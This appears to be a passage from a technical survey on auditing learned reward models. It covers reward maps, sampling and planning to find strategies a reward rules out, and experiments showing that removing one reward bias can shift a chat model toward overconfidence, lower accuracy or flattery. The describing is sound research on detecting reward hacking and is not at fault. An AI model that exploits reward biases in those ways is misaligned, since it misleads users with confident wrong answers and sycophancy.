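| Average over door positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward penalises steering towards the door, which the robot must do whenever the door is off to one side. But if the auditor plots reward against steering angle with the door fixed straight ahead, the reward is 0 at every angle. Averaging over door positions also gives 0 at every angle. The auditor can find the fault only by plotting reward against both variables together or by repeating the first plot with the door off to one side.

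In the same way, an effect that needs three variables may not appear in any two-variable plot. Six variables form 20 triples, and a full grid for each triple would require 20 million scores in total. Repeating each slice with several random values for the fixed variables requires fewer scores and can still reveal such an effect. In the door example, almost any other door position would expose the fault.

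Random sampling avoids the grid. The precision of an average depends on the number of samples, however many variables there are. But a sample can miss a small region. If a region has probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once takes about 3/p samples. Suppose a required manoeuvre keeps every variable within a particular tenth of its range. With two variables, 300 samples are enough, but with six the auditor needs 3 million. Sampling from a trained policy gives more realistic states, but it misses any region that training on the reward has led the policy to avoid.

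Saliency maps scale better to large inputs, because one gradient calculation covers every pixel on a screen. But testing an interpretation of a map requires hand-made inputs, which Michaud and colleagues note take longer to construct. Skipping those tests is risky, because Atrey and colleagues found that saliency-based explanations were often impossible to falsify.

### Strategies that nobody has thought of

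A probe compares two strategies, and someone has to supply both. In Mountain Car, the auditor already knows that the car must back up first. In an open-ended task, perhaps nobody knows which strategy the reward has ruled out.

An auditor who can recognise success can sometimes find a necessary strategy that the reward rules out without naming it in advance. Suppose the auditor collects 500 successful attempts without using the learned reward, then scores them all with it. If every one scores below some failed attempt, the reward may well rule out something that success requires. If only 40 do, the auditor can look for what those 40 have in common and check whether some situations require it. It is hard to find successful attempts that are varied enough.

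Demonstrations show that a strategy works in practice, and collecting them doesn't require a simulator. But they include only strategies that people thought of and could carry out. If the demonstrators share a false belief with the people who gave the feedback, both datasets may lack the same strategy.

**Planners** can find strategies that no person has tried, given a simulator and a test for success. The amount of computation depends on how they search. With three possible actions at each step, trying every sequence means 19,683 sequences for the nine moves in the corridor, but about 10⁵⁷ for a 120-step swing in Mountain Car. On the earlier grid of 6,461 states, value iteration needs only about 2.3 million calculations for the swing, because it reuses the value of each state. With six variables at 100 values each, though, a single sweep takes 3 × 10¹² calculations. A planner for a large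 task therefore needs guidance about which states to try, and that guidance can be biased too. For example, a planner that always tries the states nearest the flag first will be slow to try backing up the left hill.

Language models can suggest strategies for tasks that have no simulator. For maths or code, an auditor can ask a strong model for many different solutions, keep those that a program verifies, and score them with the reward model. For most other tasks, a person or another model has to judge success, and that judge may share the reward model's bias. If the language model was itself trained on similar rewards, it will seldom produce the strategies they discourage, and a version from before that training may be a better source.

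### Removing a bias and moving it elsewhere

After an auditor finds a bias, the developer has to correct it and check that the correction worked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that the usual checks can't establish this. Developers usually measure a bias on the audit distribution, which is the set of prompts and responses on which people inspect the reward model, such as the fixed pairs in a benchmark. But the consequences of the bias appear on the policy-induced distribution, which is what a chat model writes after training on the reward.

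Lamparth and colleagues describe each response by features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. A feature is spurious if changing it makes no difference to the average true reward, for a given prompt and given values of the other features. To remove a spurious feature, the developer approximates the learned reward by a weighted sum of features on the audit data, then subtracts the unwanted feature times its weight g:

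corrected reward = learned reward − g × feature

On the audit data, the correction sets the feature's weight to exactly 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged, so it is certain to pass a check of that weight on the same data.

To find out what it really achieved, the developer has to compare a chat model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether the true reward has changed and whether any other spurious feature has shifted:

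| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to fit the correction. In one worked example, with the rewards and starting model held fixed, the correction led to harmful substitution when the unwanted feature averaged 0 in the audit data and to contaminated success when it averaged −1.5.

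### Why scores on the audit data cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated, harmful or excessive one. The following example adapts their construction by giving the features everyday names, setting one correlation to a specific value and reversing the sign of another.

In a toy example, each response has a length L, a confidence C and an accuracy A. The true reward is A, and the learned reward is L + C + A. On the audit data, the three features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so correcting for length leaves C + A.

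The next step is training. Suppose the starting model's features y follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. By the exponential formula for the best policy, training on a reward with weights w gives a density proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + wᵀy/β)

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with the same covariance and a new mean of Σw/β. Write ρ for the correlation of length with confidence in the starting model and σ for its correlation with accuracy, and let confidence and accuracy be uncorrelated. Removing the weight on length then changes average confidence by −ρ/β and average accuracy by −σ/β. Here are four starting models at β = 1:

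| ρ (length and confidence) | σ (length and accuracy) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident and slightly less accurate, so a reward that no longer favours length moves the model towards such answers.

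The audit data, the true reward and both versions of the learned reward are identical in all four rows. Scores that depend only on these are therefore identical too, including ranking accuracy, correlation with the true reward and distances such as EPIC and STARC. Adding prompts or features to the audit doesn't help if the responses still come from the same fixed source. This goes further than the earlier result that low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, because here even knowing the true reward exactly on the audit data is not enough to guarantee it.

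Audit scores can be useful even though the theorem shows that they can be inconclusive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained policies on ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The reward models' accuracy on a public benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policies' performance after reinforcement learning. That correlation is useful for choosing between reward models but too weak to certify one.

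The proof also relies on audit data that differ from the starting model's own responses. If the data come from the starting model and β is known, the auditor can estimate what training would produce by weighting each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score. This estimate is unreliable for rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one response in a million and its score exceeds all others by 10β, training would raise its share to about 2 percent. A sample of 10,000 responses from the starting model would have only a 1 percent chance of containing it.

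### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To see whether substitution occurs in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested on hedged answers. They subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. The table shows the averages:

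| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the model also answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly higher confidence. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user did not change significantly.

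Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which this reward model already scores low. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" takes about 12 tokens, so at λ = 8 the penalty lowers its score by another 0.96.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the experiment did not directly test whether the reward relied more on confidence in the trained model's outputs. The penalty may also have lowered accuracy in other ways, such as by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent. The experiment used only one chat model, one reward model and one set of training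 prompts.

Features can be linked in ways developers would not expect. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours brevity could therefore also favour flattery.

### Published corrections under the same test

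Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. In each test, the reward model picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt.

One correction, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On a set of general prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But those figures pool responses to different prompts, whereas the reward model is used only to choose among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Two of the corrected reward models selected worse responses than their uncorrected versions, two selected better ones and one showed no clear difference. The differences were small, at most about two percentage points from an even split.

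The other correction is the method that Fein and colleagues used against the bias on hedging, applied here to length. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the choices of four, but the fifth won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with its uncorrected version. (Lamparth and Fein both worked on this method.)

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct for five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. They then hold those neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores a response.

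The test of the correction used reward models to label preferences, then trained chat models on those labels. For a Llama chat model, labels from a reward model with 2 billion parameters gave a length-adjusted win rate of 37.5 percent without the correction and 41.9 percent with it. Labels from an uncorrected reward model with 70 billion parameters gave 40.6 percent, even though that model was much more accurate on the RewardBench benchmark, at 96.6 percent against 89.1 percent for the small corrected one. This is further evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict training results.

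The correction also made both small reward models slightly less accurate on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, although paragraph breaks were one of the five targets. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that corrections for different features may interact. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a list of biases drawn up in advance.

### Testing what the trained model writes

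Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to certify a successful correction. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retests above. Twelve reported improvements in the trained or selected outputs but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's outputs. Some of the corrections may still work well, but the evidence to certify them is missing.

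Their positive result is that a developer can always identify the right outcome by measuring the true reward and every spurious feature in the outputs of both trained models, before and after the correction. The proof is short because those same quantities define the outcomes, but the measurements are hard to obtain.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run or having the corrected reward model pick the best of several responses, using at least two different starting models. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the spread of the scores, because changing the scale affects the result of training without changing any rankings. If the true reward falls, they can try weaker versions of the correction. If some intermediate strength improves the result, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature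 probably carried useful information.

Such a test covers only the features on the list. It also compares averages, so it would miss a change that made half the answers more confident and the other half less. And it needs a good measure of the true reward, since in the length experiment MMLU alone would not have shown the fall in accuracy.

### Putting required behaviours into the test

Another gap, especially important for necessary strategies, is that the trained model's outputs may not contain a behaviour the reward has already made rare. In the earlier example at β = 1, only 0.07 percent of answers were still hedged after training, so a sample of 1,000 outputs has about an even chance of containing no hedged answer. Someone counting hedges will notice that they have disappeared, but can't tell from the sample how the reward model would score a good one.

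Tracking spurious features doesn't reveal the loss of a required behaviour, because that behaviour isn't spurious. The loss appears only as a fall in the true reward, and averaging can make that fall tiny. If one prompt in 100 requires a clarifying question and omitting it lowers the true reward on that prompt by 1 point, the average falls by 0.01.

The choice of audit prompts can make a required behaviour look spurious. If no prompt calls for a clarifying question, asking one may not change the true reward on that data. A developer could then classify asking clarifying questions as a bias and remove any reward for it.

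Auditors therefore have to put required behaviours into the test themselves. They can choose prompts that call for a behaviour, obtain complete, good responses that show it, and compare their scores with those of the trained model's highest-scoring failures. This takes little compute compared with the earlier grids. Fifty behaviours with 20 prompts each and ten responses per prompt need only 10,000 scores. Most of the effort goes into listing the behaviours and checking that the responses are good.

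### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main methods by what they require and what they are most likely to miss. Some, such as Wehner and colleagues' paired trajectories, work with any kind of reward model.

| Method | Access needed | Largest setting in the experiments above | Needs a known strategy? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward map | Scores for chosen states | 10 × 10 gridworld in full; larger tasks as slices or curves | Only to judge whether a low-scoring region matters | Joint effects of variables that the plot leaves out |
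| Long-run action-preference map | Scores and the environment's dynamics | 3 × 3 gridworld | No, if the auditor can recognise success | Narrow margins between actions, when values are estimates |
| Saliency map | Scores or gradients | Atari games | No | Whether a feature affects the best policy |
| Altered inputs and paired trajectories | Scores, often a simulator | Videos of real robots | Yes | Strategies that nobody supplies |
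| Decision-tree reward | Control over how the reward is learned | Atari games | No | Distinctions that the tree can't represent |
| Relearning test | An environment and computing power for training | Simulated robots and Atari games | Only to tell a bad reward from poor training | Faults that the new agent never encounters |
| Distance between rewards | The true reward or a substitute | Simulated robot arm | No | Decisive transitions that are rare in the sample |
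| Scoring every one-token answer | Scores | Reward model with 27 billion parameters | No, but needs a human ranking | Anything longer than one token |
| Altered pairs of responses | Scores and a way to edit text | Reward models with 8 billion parameters | Yes | Behaviours that nobody thinks to test |
| Automated bias search | Scores, language models and a judge | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | No | Behaviours missing from the sampled responses |
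| Features inside the reward model | The model's weights | Reward models with 7 billion parameters | No, but some versions need a list of features | Features that no test response activates |
| Trained outputs with tracked features | Training or best-of-several selection, and a measure of true reward | Chat model with 3 billion parameters | No, but needs a list of features | Untracked features and behaviours that are already rare |

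An audit of a large reward model can still be a small test. The one-token method has been run on the largest model in the table, but it covers only about 130,000 options for each prompt.
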